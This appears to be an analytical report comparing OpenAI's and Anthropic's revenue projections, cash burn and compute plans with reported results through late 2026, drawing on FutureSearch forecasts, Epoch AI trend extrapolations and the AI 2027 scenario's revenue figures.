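| 2024 | – | – | – | – | 100 | – |
| Early 2025 | 13 | 29 | 54 | 86 | 125 | 174 |
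| Third quarter of 2025 | 13 | 30 | 60 | 100 | 145 | 200 |
| February 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | over 280 |
| July 2026 | – | 36 | about 90 (derived) | – | – | 350 |
| December 2026 | – | 35 | 105 | – | – | – |

The 2024 figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. The two 2025 sets come from The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* and *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025), which both relay reports in The Information. The February figure comes from Ghaffary's *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (2026), the July figures from the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*, and the December figures from Dina.

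The July entry for 2027 is an inference. OpenAI projected total revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting 2026 and 2030 leaves $454 billion for 2027 through 2029. If revenue grows by the same factor each year from 2027 to 2030, revenue in 2027 would be about $90 billion.

Nearly every revision was upwards. OpenAI's revenue projection for 2030 doubled between early 2025 and July 2026, and the year it expected to pass $100 billion moved from 2029 to 2028 and then to 2027. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had hinted at 2027 long before OpenAI gave investors that date. When a podcast host suggested that revenue might top $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman replied, "How about '27?", as Fortune (2025) reported on 1 November 2025. At the time, OpenAI was projecting $60 billion for 2027.

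### Actual revenue against the projections

Anthropic gave investors two revenue projections for 2025, a base case of $2 billion and an optimistic case of $4 billion. In mid-2025, The Information argued that the optimistic case was "well within sight" because the company's run rate had already passed $4 billion. Anthropic had recognized only $1.16 billion in the first half of the year, according to Tully. It needed another $2.84 billion in the second half to reach the optimistic case, and it took in more than $3.4 billion.

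The next table compares projected and actual revenue in billions of dollars. The 2026 figure for OpenAI is an estimate, but its revenue for three quarters of that year is already known.

| Company and year | Projected | When projected | Actual | Actual ÷ projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (base case) | 2 | by early 2025 | 4.585 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, 2025 (optimistic case) | 4 | by early 2025 | 4.585 | 1.15 |
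| OpenAI, 2025 | 13 | early 2025 | 13.07 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 29 | early 2025 | about 35 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 30 | third quarter of 2025 | about 35 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 36 | July 2026 | about 35 | 0.97 |

The projections for 2027 were even less accurate, because the companies reached them a year early. In 2025, the two companies' optimistic projections for 2027 totaled $85 billion. Reports at the time put Anthropic's part at $34.5 billion, and most of the rest was OpenAI's. Their combined revenue for 2026 should be about $88 billion. Anthropic passed $34.5 billion in the first half of October 2026, and its revenue for the full year should be at least 50% higher.

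Early in 2026, Epoch AI noted that both companies also expected to grow more slowly that year than they had been growing. OpenAI did slow down. Its run rate had been growing 3.4x a year since it passed $1 billion, but it grew about 2.5x between the end of 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year on the same measure, and by October its run rate was already nine times its level at the start of the year.

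### The targets OpenAI missed

OpenAI has done worse against its internal targets than against its investor projections. It missed its monthly revenue targets early in 2026, when its run rate stayed near $25 billion, according to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* (2026), which cites Reuters. ChatGPT also levelled off at around 900 million weekly users, short of its target of 1 billion. Growth recovered over the summer but stalled again in the autumn. By the end of November, the run rate was about 20% below plan.

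If $50 billion was 20% below target, the target was about $62 billion, which is the figure FutureSearch lists as OpenAI's internal target for mid-2027. OpenAI seems to have brought that target forward by about seven months after its strong summer, and then missed it.

The autumn miss came too late to make much difference to 2026 revenue. If the run rate had risen steadily from $50 billion at the end of September to $62 billion at the end of November and kept climbing, OpenAI would have earned only about $2 billion more by the end of December. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects nearly $13 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter, almost as much as in all of 2025. Most of the lost revenue will fall in 2027, because OpenAI will start the year from a lower run rate.

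Advertising revenue is also behind projections. OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Its advertising run rate was $1 billion at the end of August, and FutureSearch expects it to reach about $1.8 billion by December. On that path, advertising would bring in roughly $0.6 billion over the year, a quarter of the projection. OpenAI will therefore come close to its projected total revenue for 2026 with far less from advertising than it planned.

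### Costs were much harder to predict

In early 2025, OpenAI expected to burn about $8 billion in cash in 2026. It raised the figure to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2025, to $25 billion in February 2026 and to $45 billion by December. OpenAI is taking in about $6 billion more revenue and burning $37 billion more cash than it first projected.

OpenAI also lost far more than it had forecast. In 2024 its documents suggested that it could lose $14 billion in 2026, excluding stock-based pay. FutureSearch puts the first-quarter operating loss, also excluding stock-based pay, at $6.95 billion. The losses reported on the same basis for the next two quarters were $10.1 billion and $10.9 billion, which brings the nine-month total to about $28 billion.

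Much of the extra money is going into computing. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect computing costs of around $600 billion by 2030, and by July it had raised the figure to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). That is slightly more than the $840 billion of revenue OpenAI projected for 2026 to 2030. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain earns $1.40 for each dollar it spends on computing in 2027, whereas OpenAI's plan averages about $0.98 over five years.

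OpenAI has also pushed back the date when it expects to stop burning cash. In the early 2025 projection, it expected to generate $12 billion in cash in 2029. By the third quarter of 2025, it expected to burn another $8 billion that year and to generate cash only in 2030. The July 2026 presentation showed a total burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. 鲍 (2026) points out in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* that this was lower than the $305 billion OpenAI had forecast in May. OpenAI has since raised its estimate for 2026, however.

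### OpenAI now projects a tripling in 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, projected $140 billion in 2027 revenue for OpenBrain, its fictional leading company. That was 2.6 times OpenAI's own projection for that year at the time. The scenario had OpenBrain's revenue growing 3.1x in 2027, while OpenAI expected its own to grow 1.9x. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI still expected only 2x.

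OpenAI now expects its revenue to triple in 2027, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. OpenBrain's revenue grows by almost exactly the same factor in the scenario, but OpenAI's projected 2027 revenue is still a quarter lower because it starts from a smaller base.

This target is ambitious after the autumn stall. If OpenAI's run rate is still $50 billion at the start of 2027, it would have to grow steadily to about $190 billion by the end of December, or 3.8x, for the year's revenue to reach $105 billion. That is much faster than OpenAI grew in 2026. If the run rate instead started at the $62 billion OpenAI had planned for November, growth of about 2.6x would be enough. The projection would make much more sense if OpenAI had made it before the stall, but press reports don't give its date.

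### Slower growth than the talk of AGI suggests

The 2025 projections describe a fast-growing but otherwise ordinary business. In the early 2025 version, revenue grows 2.2x in 2026, with growth slowing each year to 1.4x in 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*, citing a comparison by Epoch AI, notes that even this would have been extraordinary by historical standards. But if a company expected to sell human-level workers by the end of the decade, we might expect it to project growth that speeds up when they arrive.

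In early 2025, OpenAI projected $10 billion of revenue in 2027 from agents priced at $2,000 to $20,000 a month each. About six months later, it had raised its total revenue projection for 2027 but cut the agent portion to $7 billion. At the lowest price, that pays for fewer than 300,000 agents for a year. The increases were in ChatGPT subscriptions and in a category that combines new products and free users, including possible advertising. The agent figures probably leave out some of the value of agents, since OpenAI also planned to build its Operator agent more deeply into ChatGPT, but they are far too low to imply mass automation of office work.

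By 2026 the gap between OpenAI's projections and Amodei's expectations had narrowed. Amodei expects the industry to have trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. OpenAI currently accounts for at most a quarter of the industry's revenue. If it kept that share, its July projection of $350 billion for 2030 would imply an industry of at least $1.4 trillion, up from $800 billion under its third-quarter 2025 projection. The newer figure is still smaller and later than Amodei expects. After tripling in 2027, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow only about 1.5x a year to reach $350 billion.

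### How much do these projections reveal?

In 2025, sceptics of short timelines argued that the labs' revenue projections showed what the companies really believed. If Anthropic expected AGI by 2027, they said, it would have projected more than $34.5 billion of revenue for that year, given that Microsoft's annual revenue was already about $250 billion.

The usual reply was that revenue might grow 2x to 4x a year until shortly before AGI. A company could then use its best systems for AI research instead of selling them, and its revenue would take off only afterwards. No company would put such an intelligence explosion in an investor presentation, because most investors wouldn't believe it and the rest couldn't check the numbers. The sceptics answered that people who argued this believed the companies when they said AGI was near, but not when they implied that it wasn't.

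That answer works against anyone who relies on the companies' word. It is weaker against people who base their timelines on what the models can do, who can reasonably ignore both the speeches and the projections. The sceptics' argument has also weakened since 2025, because Anthropic earned the $34.5 billion a year early. The low projection may have reflected Anthropic's beliefs, but it underestimated how fast revenue would grow.

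Companies have a reason to project too much revenue, since high projections help them raise money and justify a high valuation. Computing contracts add to the pressure, because a company needs to project enough revenue to pay for them. Anthropic's prospectus lists $630 billion of infrastructure deals, and Tully reports that the company can't cancel deals worth 70% of that total. Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data centre business depend on OpenAI contracts for a considerable part of their future revenue, according to 鲍. When OpenAI raised its computing plan by 43% between February and July, it also raised its revenue projection for 2030 by about 25%. Better sales over the summer could explain part of the increase in projected revenue, but the projection may also partly follow from the spending plan.

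A company also has a reason to project too little, because beating its last projection makes it look better if it expects to raise money again or list its shares. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so Nadella is hardly neutral, but the annual totals up to then don't contradict him. OpenAI may have set internal targets to push its staff and given investors numbers it was more confident of reaching.

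So far the companies have not inflated their near-term revenue projections. This is much weaker evidence about the figures for 2029 and 2030, which no one can test yet and which matter most for whether OpenAI can pay for its computing.

### FutureSearch's independent forecasts

FutureSearch has no stake in OpenAI's fundraising, so its forecasts are a useful comparison. In May 2025 it expected OpenAI's run rate to reach $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% chance that it would be between $11 billion and $70 billion, according to FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025).

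This forecast was lower than OpenAI's own projection of $54 billion for 2027, which corresponds to a run rate of about that amount in the middle of the year. It was also far below the $100 billion by mid-2027 that FutureSearch had estimated for OpenBrain, the leading company in *AI 2027*. FutureSearch therefore gave OpenAI less than a 10% chance of matching OpenBrain's revenue.

OpenAI was much closer to the truth. Its run rate passed the central estimate of $39 billion around August 2026, more than ten months early. The range has held up better, since a run rate of $50 billion is still within it. OpenAI would have to grow by more than 40% in seven months to exceed the top of the range, $70 billion, by mid-2027.

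FutureSearch attributed most of the uncertainty to agents. In its central forecast, agents brought in only $3.7 billion by mid-2027, mostly from research assistants that need human supervision, and there were no AI software engineers. Only the most optimistic scenario had agents replacing workers in jobs such as programming. In the most pessimistic scenario, revenue peaked in 2026 and then fell because of competition from Microsoft, departing staff and a shortage of data centres. FutureSearch also expected falling prices and easy switching between suppliers to hold back sales to developers, which were the main source of Anthropic's rapid growth.

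FutureSearch has since changed its forecast for mid-2027 several times:

| Forecast made | OpenAI's latest reported run rate | Forecast for mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | about $8 billion | $39 billion |
| 10 June 2026 | about $25 billion | $42 billion |
| 20 August 2026 | over $40 billion | $64.5 billion |
| 16 October 2026 | about $50 billion | $92 billion |
| 14 November 2026 | about $50 billion | $95 billion |

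The June 2026 forecast was the worst of these. FutureSearch made it after OpenAI's run rate had stayed near $25 billion for months. It expected OpenAI to take a year to reach $42 billion, but OpenAI took about three months. FutureSearch's forecast for mid-2027 more than doubled between June and November. Because the forecasts change this much with each new run rate, they add little information beyond it.

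In November, FutureSearch gave a central estimate of $95 billion, with an 80% range of $64 billion to $145 billion. The central estimate is now fairly close to OpenAI's own projection of $105 billion in revenue for 2027, but FutureSearch published it three weeks before the report that OpenAI's run rate had been flat since September. Growing from $50 billion at the end of November to $95 billion at the end of June would require a pace equivalent to 3x a year. Reaching the bottom of the range would require an increase of only 28% over the same seven months.

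## What do Epoch AI's extrapolations show, and how unusual is this growth?

In February 2026, Epoch AI fitted growth trends to Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue and extrapolated them. Anthropic's revenue is on course to finish 2026 close to its trend, while OpenAI's was about a fifth below its trend at the end of November. Almost no earlier company of their size has grown as fast as either.

### The revenue database

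The trends are based on Epoch AI's AI Companies database, which began in September 2025 with seven companies and 30 revenue reports and now has 11 companies and 74 reports.

Epoch AI collects statements from the companies and their executives, and reports in established media, which usually rely on insiders or leaked documents. It uses no proprietary data, so anyone can check an entry against its source. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes three ratings: "confident" for specific figures from official sources, "likely" for credible press reports and "uncertain" for anything weaker.

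Many reports give a run rate. When a report gives only quarterly revenue, Epoch AI scales it up to a year. It doesn't treat a full year's revenue as a run rate. Some reports give "annual recurring revenue", which leaves out one-off sales. Epoch AI includes these figures in the same series because it expects the difference to be small.

Epoch AI warns that no single entry is completely reliable, because companies sometimes make false claims and use different accounting methods. The revenue data also mainly covers companies that sell little besides AI, so Google is a large gap. Chinese companies matter less for now, since the six leading ones earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

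The September report had OpenAI's run rate nearing $70 billion. According to a note in Epoch AI's database, that figure came from investors who tried to include the money that cloud partners had collected for OpenAI's models and not shared with OpenAI. The $50 billion figure that replaced it excludes this money.

The $70 billion is therefore closer to the way Anthropic counts its own sales. If the investors' estimate was right, the two companies were almost level on gross booking at the end of September, with $71 billion for Anthropic and nearly $70 billion for OpenAI. On net booking, Anthropic led by about $14 billion to $17 billion. The gap is wider on net booking because cloud partners seem to keep a far larger share of what customers spend on OpenAI's models. Gross figures are better for judging how much customers value the models, and net figures are better for judging how much money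 each company has to spend.

### How Epoch AI estimated the crossover

In 2025, Epoch AI fitted a trend to OpenAI's revenue. Revenue grew at a rate of 13.8x a year between March and December 2023, then 3.2x a year up to August 2025. Extending the slower rate gave a run rate of just over $20 billion at the end of 2025, which was about right.

On 19 February 2026, Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI published *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI in annualized revenue by mid-2026*. For each company, they used only figures from the date it first reported a $1 billion run rate onward. This compares the companies at a similar stage and leaves out the years when revenue was tiny, but Anthropic's trend then covers little more than a year.

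Epoch AI then fitted a constant growth rate to each company's revenue figures and found growth of 3.4x a year for OpenAI and 10x for Anthropic. The fits explained 99% of the variation in OpenAI's figures and 98% in Anthropic's. The two trends met in August 2026, at about $43 billion.

The date follows from how far behind Anthropic was and how much faster it was growing:

years until crossover = ln(OpenAI's run rate ÷ Anthropic's) / ln(Anthropic's growth factor ÷ OpenAI's)

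A mid-August crossover implies that OpenAI's trend line was at about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and Anthropic's was at about $10 billion. OpenAI's line was 1.95 times as high, but Anthropic's annual growth factor was 2.94 times as large. Dividing the logarithms of these ratios, 0.67 and 1.08, shows that the gap closes in 0.62 years, or about seven and a half months. Anthropic's reported run rate was $9 billion, slightly below its trend line, and starting from that figure would delay the crossover by about six weeks.

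Epoch AI gave 90% intervals of 3.3x to 3.6x for OpenAI's growth, 8x to 12x for Anthropic's, and February 2026 to April 2027 for the crossover. These intervals cover only the statistical noise in the data and assume a constant trend that continues. They leave out the main risk to such a forecast, which is that competition, price cuts or a saturated market will change the growth rate. In its newsletter, Epoch AI called extrapolation an "aggressive" way to forecast revenue.

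Epoch AI also tested whether Anthropic's growth had already changed. A model in which growth slowed to 7x a year in July 2025 fitted the data better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Epoch AI put the odds in favour of this model at 7 to 1 but described the evidence as weak. On the slower trend, the crossover would come in December 2026.

The companies' own plans implied a still later date. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for growth of about 2.2x in 2026, and Anthropic was projecting 4x or less. At those rates, with OpenAI starting from $20 billion and Anthropic from $9 billion, their revenues would be equal in about May 2027.

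### Anthropic overtook OpenAI months earlier

In one week in spring 2026, OpenAI confirmed revenue of $2 billion a month and Anthropic confirmed a run rate of $30 billion, according to SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue*. Interpolating between the reported figures suggests that Anthropic passed OpenAI in the second half of March, at a run rate of about $25 billion. That date is almost five months before Epoch AI's central estimate, though within its 90% interval, and the run rate is little more than half the predicted level.

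How the companies book revenue doesn't change this much. If both booked it net, the crossover would come about a week later. Gross booking makes a bigger difference. If OpenAI's gross figure was 1.4 times its reported one in the spring, as it seems to have been in September, Anthropic would have passed OpenAI around the end of April, still more than three months early.

Most of the error came from Anthropic, whose run rate grew 3.3x in the first quarter, compared with the 1.8x its trend implied. OpenAI grew by about 25%, less than the 36% its trend implied. The apparent slowdown since July 2025 was a poor predictor of later growth. When Epoch AI published the analysis, Anthropic was already growing faster than it ever had at this scale. Any slowdown in the figures for autumn 2026 may be a poor predictor too.

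### Where the same trends lead by the end of 2026

Extending the two trends to 31 December gives about $102 billion for Anthropic and $68 billion for OpenAI. The next table compares the trends with reported run rates, in billions of dollars. The trend figures assume a mid-August crossover, and moving it to the start or end of the month would change the December figures by up to 10%.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic trend | Anthropic reported | OpenAI trend | OpenAI reported |
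|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | 18 | 30 | 27 | 25 |
| End of July | 39 | 65 | 41 | over 40 (August) |
| End of October | 69 | 81 | 55 | about 50 |
| End of November | 84 | none found | 61 | about 50 |
| End of December | 102 | – | 68 | – |

If Anthropic keeps growing at its August to October rate of 2.4x a year, it will finish 2026 at about $94 billion, 8% below the trend. Two more months of growth like October's would put it slightly above the trend. Either result would be close to a forecast that many people would have called reckless. One reader of Epoch AI's newsletter thought growth of 3x to 5x was much more likely, and said Anthropic would be lucky to catch up with OpenAI by the end of the year.

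The close match is partly luck, however, because the forecast assumed steady 10x growth, and a much faster quarter made up for slower ones. Anthropic's revenue was about two-thirds above its trend in the spring and summer, and has since grown more slowly than the trend. From early April to the end of October, it grew at a rate of about 5.5x a year.

OpenAI's revenue dipped below its trend in the spring but was back on it at the end of September, at about $50 billion. It then fell behind again as growth stalled. The trend implied $61 billion at the end of November, close to the $62 billion that OpenAI seems to have set as its internal target. The company may have planned for its past growth to continue.

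The trends become much less believable after 2026. Another year of 10x growth would put Anthropic's revenue at about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, compared with about $225 billion at its recent growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that its spending on computing is growing only 4x a year. If revenue grew 10x a year, each dollar spent on computing would have to bring in 2.5 times as much revenue as the year before. Anthropic could manage that for a while by giving customers a larger share of its chips, but eventually it would need much higher prices or much more efficient models.

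### Growth of the two companies combined

Epoch AI's You and Bye calculated that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and that by August 2026 it had already grown 3.5x in less than eight months. They also noticed signs of slowing during 2026.

The table splits 2026 into three periods and adds the figures for October. The annual rates for these periods are rough.

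| Period | Combined run rate ($ billion) | Equivalent annual growth | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.1 to 6.5 | 3.1x | 7.4 |
| 2025 | 6.5 to 30 | 4.7x | 5.4 |
| January to March 2026 | 30 to 55 | 11x | 3.4 |
| April to July 2026 | 55 to 105 | 7x | 4.3 |
| August to October 2026 | 105 to 131 | 2.4x | 9.4 |

Growth was slower from August to October than in 2024, but growth for 2026 as a whole will look much like 2025's. If neither Anthropic nor OpenAI grew after October, the year's growth would be 4.4x. If Anthropic reaches $94 billion and OpenAI stays at $50 billion, it will be 4.8x. Annual growth figures will therefore show no slowdown until well into 2027.

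Combining the companies' revenue leaves out growth that comes from customers switching between them. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's run rate grew 3.3x while the combined figure grew 1.8x. The combined figure is a better measure of how quickly demand was rising.

Combined revenue grows at an average of the two companies' rates, weighted by their size, so growth speeds up as the faster company becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company speeds up. In 2024, OpenAI grew about 2.75x and Anthropic 11.5x, but Anthropic was much smaller. If both had repeated those rates in 2025, combined growth would have risen from 3.1x to about 4.1x. So roughly three-fifths of the acceleration between 2024 and 2025 came from Anthropic's greater weight in the total. The rest came from OpenAI, which sped up to about 3.7x, while Anthropic slowed slightly.

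The surge in early 2026 was too large for this effect to explain. At their 2025 growth rates, the companies would have reached a combined $44 billion or so by the end of March, but they reached $55 billion.

### Which companies have grown this fast before?

In *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, Epoch AI found that only seven US companies in the past half-century had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within ten years, The Decoder reports. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and Google took ten. Epoch AI's chart also includes Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, according to the news site Aigazine. Reaching $10 billion quickly does not guarantee reaching $100 billion, as the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy both grew fast but had not passed $40 billion.

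A tenfold rise in revenue over seven years averages 39% growth a year. OpenAI projected the same rise in about three years, which requires 115% a year. Epoch AI considered this unprecedented, and the companies have since grown faster than that.

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and should be about $53 billion in 2026. If its run rate is $94 billion at the start of 2027, growth of about 13% during the year would bring 2027 revenue above $100 billion. Its annual revenue would then have risen from less than $10 billion to more than $100 billion in two years. OpenAI would do almost the same if it met its projection of $105 billion for 2027, but the autumn stall makes that doubtful.

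You and Bye say it is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue to keep doubling every year. They quote Exponential View as saying that software companies usually have a burst of growth and then level off within a year or two of finding a product that sells.

Critics have offered three counterexamples. Zoom briefly doubled its revenue every quarter during the Covid-19 pandemic, from a run rate of over $1 billion. Moderna's revenue grew about 2.5x in one quarter of 2021, from a run rate of about $7 billion. Nvidia has roughly doubled its revenue each year since its run rate reached $100 billion.

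Defenders of the claim reply that the pandemic created a sudden, temporary need for video calls and vaccines, whereas Anthropic grew because it improved its product. They add, correctly, that Anthropic grew faster in its best quarter than Zoom or Moderna did in theirs, and from a higher starting point, though Moderna came fairly close. Anthropic differs mainly in how long its growth has lasted. Growth at Zoom and Moderna soon collapsed, while Anthropic's run rate rose another 2.7x in the seven months after its best quarter. The pandemic cases still show that one extraordinary quarter is weak evidence about growth over the next few years, and You and Bye themselves consider it possible that coding agents gave the AI companies only a temporary boost.

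Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and the data centres that serve them, so its growth is part of the same boom and can't show that such booms are common. It does show that a company can keep doubling its revenue at $100 billion a year, which weakens the argument that size alone will soon stop OpenAI and Anthropic from growing this fast. But much of the money spent on Nvidia's chips comes from investors and large technology companies betting on future demand, while OpenAI and Anthropic need customers who will pay for AI now.

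### Six years to the size of the world economy

If the companies' combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach an absurd level, roughly the size of the world economy, by late 2032. You and Bye start from about $100 billion in August 2026 and compare it with a world economy of very roughly $100 trillion a year, a thousand times as much. Revenue that triples every year grows a thousandfold in ln(1000) / ln(3) = 6.3 years.

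If the trend continued, the leading AI companies would match the revenue of the largest technology companies within one or two years. In less than four years, their revenue would equal one year's growth in the world economy.

You and Bye call this calculation "very naive" and not a reasonable forecast. They expect the usual slowdown in growth if the companies run out of easy technical improvements and new customers. Revenue also isn't the same as a share of the world economy. When a bank buys AI services, economists subtract the payment from the bank's output to avoid counting the same output twice. You and Bye leave the exact relationship open, but note that an industry with more than $10 trillion in revenue would have a dramatic effect on the world. At 3x growth a year, the two companies would reach that level in late 2030.

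The date also depends heavily on the growth rate. Starting from the October total of $131 billion, revenue would reach $100 trillion in about six years at 3x a year, seven and a half at 2.4x, and nine and a half at 2x. At 1.5x, which is faster than Tesla or Meta grew, it would take more than 16 years.

You and Bye use the calculation to show that, within about six years, either revenue growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy. We can't tell from the trend which will happen, because revenue could keep growing this fast for that long only if AI became able to do a large part of the world's work, and people disagree about whether it will.

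They treat each further year of tripling as evidence that AI is on a different path from earlier technologies. By their count, combined revenue would have to reach about $315 billion a year by August 2027 to triple again. If it kept growing at its August to October 2026 pace, it would reach about $255 billion by then.

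## Where does the revenue come from, and is it the kind the scenario expected?

AI agents have probably driven most of the growth in AI revenue in 2026, as *AI 2027* predicted. But the agents that bring in large sums mostly write software, and companies use them as tools for their programmers. The scenario's path to $100 billion depended on agents that could replace workers in several kinds of office job.

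### How OpenBrain gets to $100 billion

FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* sets out how a company that started from OpenAI's position in early 2025 could reach a run rate of about $100 billion by mid-2027. FutureSearch considered four sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, tools that help office workers (such as Microsoft 365 Copilot), agents that do whole jobs or large parts of them, and the application programming interface (API), through which developers pay to use a company's models in their own products. The table gives run rates in billions of dollars.

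| Source | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 3.8 | 14.5 | 3.8x |
| Enterprise tools | 2.3 | 17.4 | 7.6x |
| Agents | 0.5 | 62.6 | 125x |
| Total | 6.6 | 94.5 | 14.3x |

The rows for 2027 add up to $94.5 billion, but FutureSearch's text gives $99 billion. The rows for 2025 also fall short of the $7 billion in the text. The difference in both years may be API sales, which have no row of their own. FutureSearch rejected API sales as a main source of growth.

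Agents therefore had to supply two-thirds of the revenue, and FutureSearch thought OpenAI could not reach $100 billion by mid-2027 without them. FutureSearch expected agents to work as personal assistants, customer service staff, analysts and other knowledge workers, software engineers, and researchers. An agent that replaced a full-time employee could cost a large fraction of a salary and still save the customer money.

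This was an account of how the scenario could come true, and FutureSearch's own central forecast for agents was far lower.

### What OpenAI sells

The Information reported that nearly all of OpenAI's revenue in mid-2025 came from ChatGPT subscriptions. Willison writes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but only 50 million paying consumers, or 5.6%. At $20 a month each, those subscribers would pay $12 billion a year, about half of OpenAI's run rate at the time.

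Business customers have since become more important, though it is unclear by how much. In November 2026, FutureSearch wrote both that consumer subscriptions supply about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and that business revenue has overtaken consumer revenue. The 60% figure is probably out of date. In the spring, it would have meant $15 billion a year, or $25 a month from each of 50 million subscribers, which is believable because some people buy more expensive plans. By the autumn, 60% of $50 billion would have meant $50 a month from each of the same 50 million people, which seems too high.

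If businesses now supply half of OpenAI's revenue, they pay it around $25 billion a year. That is already more than the $17.4 billion FutureSearch forecast for enterprise tools in mid-2027, but OpenAI's business revenue also includes API sales and coding agents, and there seems to be no reliable public breakdown. OpenAI's consumer revenue seems to have reached the $14.5 billion FutureSearch forecast about a year early.

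Advertising, which FutureSearch's breakdown did not include, is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI launched it in February 2026, and within six weeks 600 advertisers had brought the advertising run rate to $100 million. By the end of August it was $1 billion, about 2.5% of OpenAI's total run rate. A circulated figure of $3 billion was calculated by scaling up a single shopping day to a full year, so it is a poor guide to normal advertising revenue.

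FutureSearch sees limits to advertising's growth. Only about 2% of ChatGPT prompts involve products someone could buy, and the price of a thousand views has fallen from $60 to as little as $25. One tracker found advertisements in 49% of US replies by late May, so OpenAI can't add many more and would have to earn more from each.

### What Anthropic sells

In its prospectus, Anthropic divides its revenue into fees for metered use and subscriptions. 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese technology publication's analysis of the filing, gives these figures in billions of dollars:

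| Type of revenue | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Metered use | 3.80 (83%) | 13.06 (80%) |
| Subscriptions | 0.79 (17%) | 3.22 (20%) |

Anthropic's subscriptions include the Pro and Max plans for individuals and the Team and Enterprise plans for organizations. The company doesn't report revenue from the two groups separately, but individual subscribers must provide less than a fifth of its revenue, a much smaller share than at OpenAI.

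Companies account for most of the metered use, and many of them buy it through a cloud provider. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026.

Metered use covers more than software that developers build on the API. Willison reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have taken steps to keep large customers on API prices instead of offering steep discounts as they did before. When a company's programmers use a coding agent at those prices, the revenue counts as metered use, so the split in the prospectus doesn't show how much revenue comes from agents.

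### Coding agents in numbers

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. Its revenue run rate was over $500 million in September and later passed $2.5 billion, a figure Kokotajlo and colleagues date to early February 2026, so it doubled about every two months over that period. Interpolating Anthropic's total run rate suggests that Claude Code's share of it rose from about a twelfth to a sixth.

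The $2.5 billion figure for Claude Code is now badly out of date, but analysts kept using it for months. PitchBook (2026) quoted it in a report on the second quarter, and an analyst repeated it in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* after Anthropic's total had reached $65 billion. If Claude Code had kept its February share of that total, its run rate would have been $13 billion or $14 billion by the end of October. The true figure may well be higher, since the same analyst called Claude Code the biggest catalyst of Anthropic's growth.

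Claude Code's sales also exclude what Anthropic earns from coding tools that other companies build on its models. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $1.1 billion in total. Anthropic didn't name them, but some investors had earlier guessed that its two largest customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both AI coding tools. If they were right, these two tools brought in almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue that year, not counting Claude Code.

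Less is known about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*, an analysis of corporate AI spending, cites OpenAI data that put Codex at 5 million weekly users in June 2026. Its revenue depends on how much those users pay. It would be $1.2 billion a year if each paid $20 a month, and $12 billion if each paid $200.

FutureSearch and PitchBook both put Anthropic's share of the enterprise coding market at 54%, and FutureSearch puts OpenAI's at 21%. OpenAI's share may have grown since then, because coding was one reason its revenue jumped in July.

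### Agents arrived, but mostly as tools for programmers

FutureSearch was right that the growth would come from agents. Evans argued at the end of May 2026 that the surge in demand came entirely from AI coding. The timing supports this, because Anthropic's revenue rose sharply soon after coding agents improved. But coding agents don't explain all of the revenue. Evans also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already had a combined run rate of $30 billion at the end of 2025, before these agents worked well.

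Much of the money for agents now arrives through the API, so FutureSearch was wrong to dismiss the API, at least as a way of charging, and to treat API sales and agents as alternatives. If metered use still made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue at the end of October, it was bringing in about $65 billion a year, slightly more than FutureSearch expected from all agents by mid-2027. Some of that money pays for chatbots and other simpler products, and some subscribers also use agents, so Anthropic's revenue from agents could be higher or lower than $65 billion.

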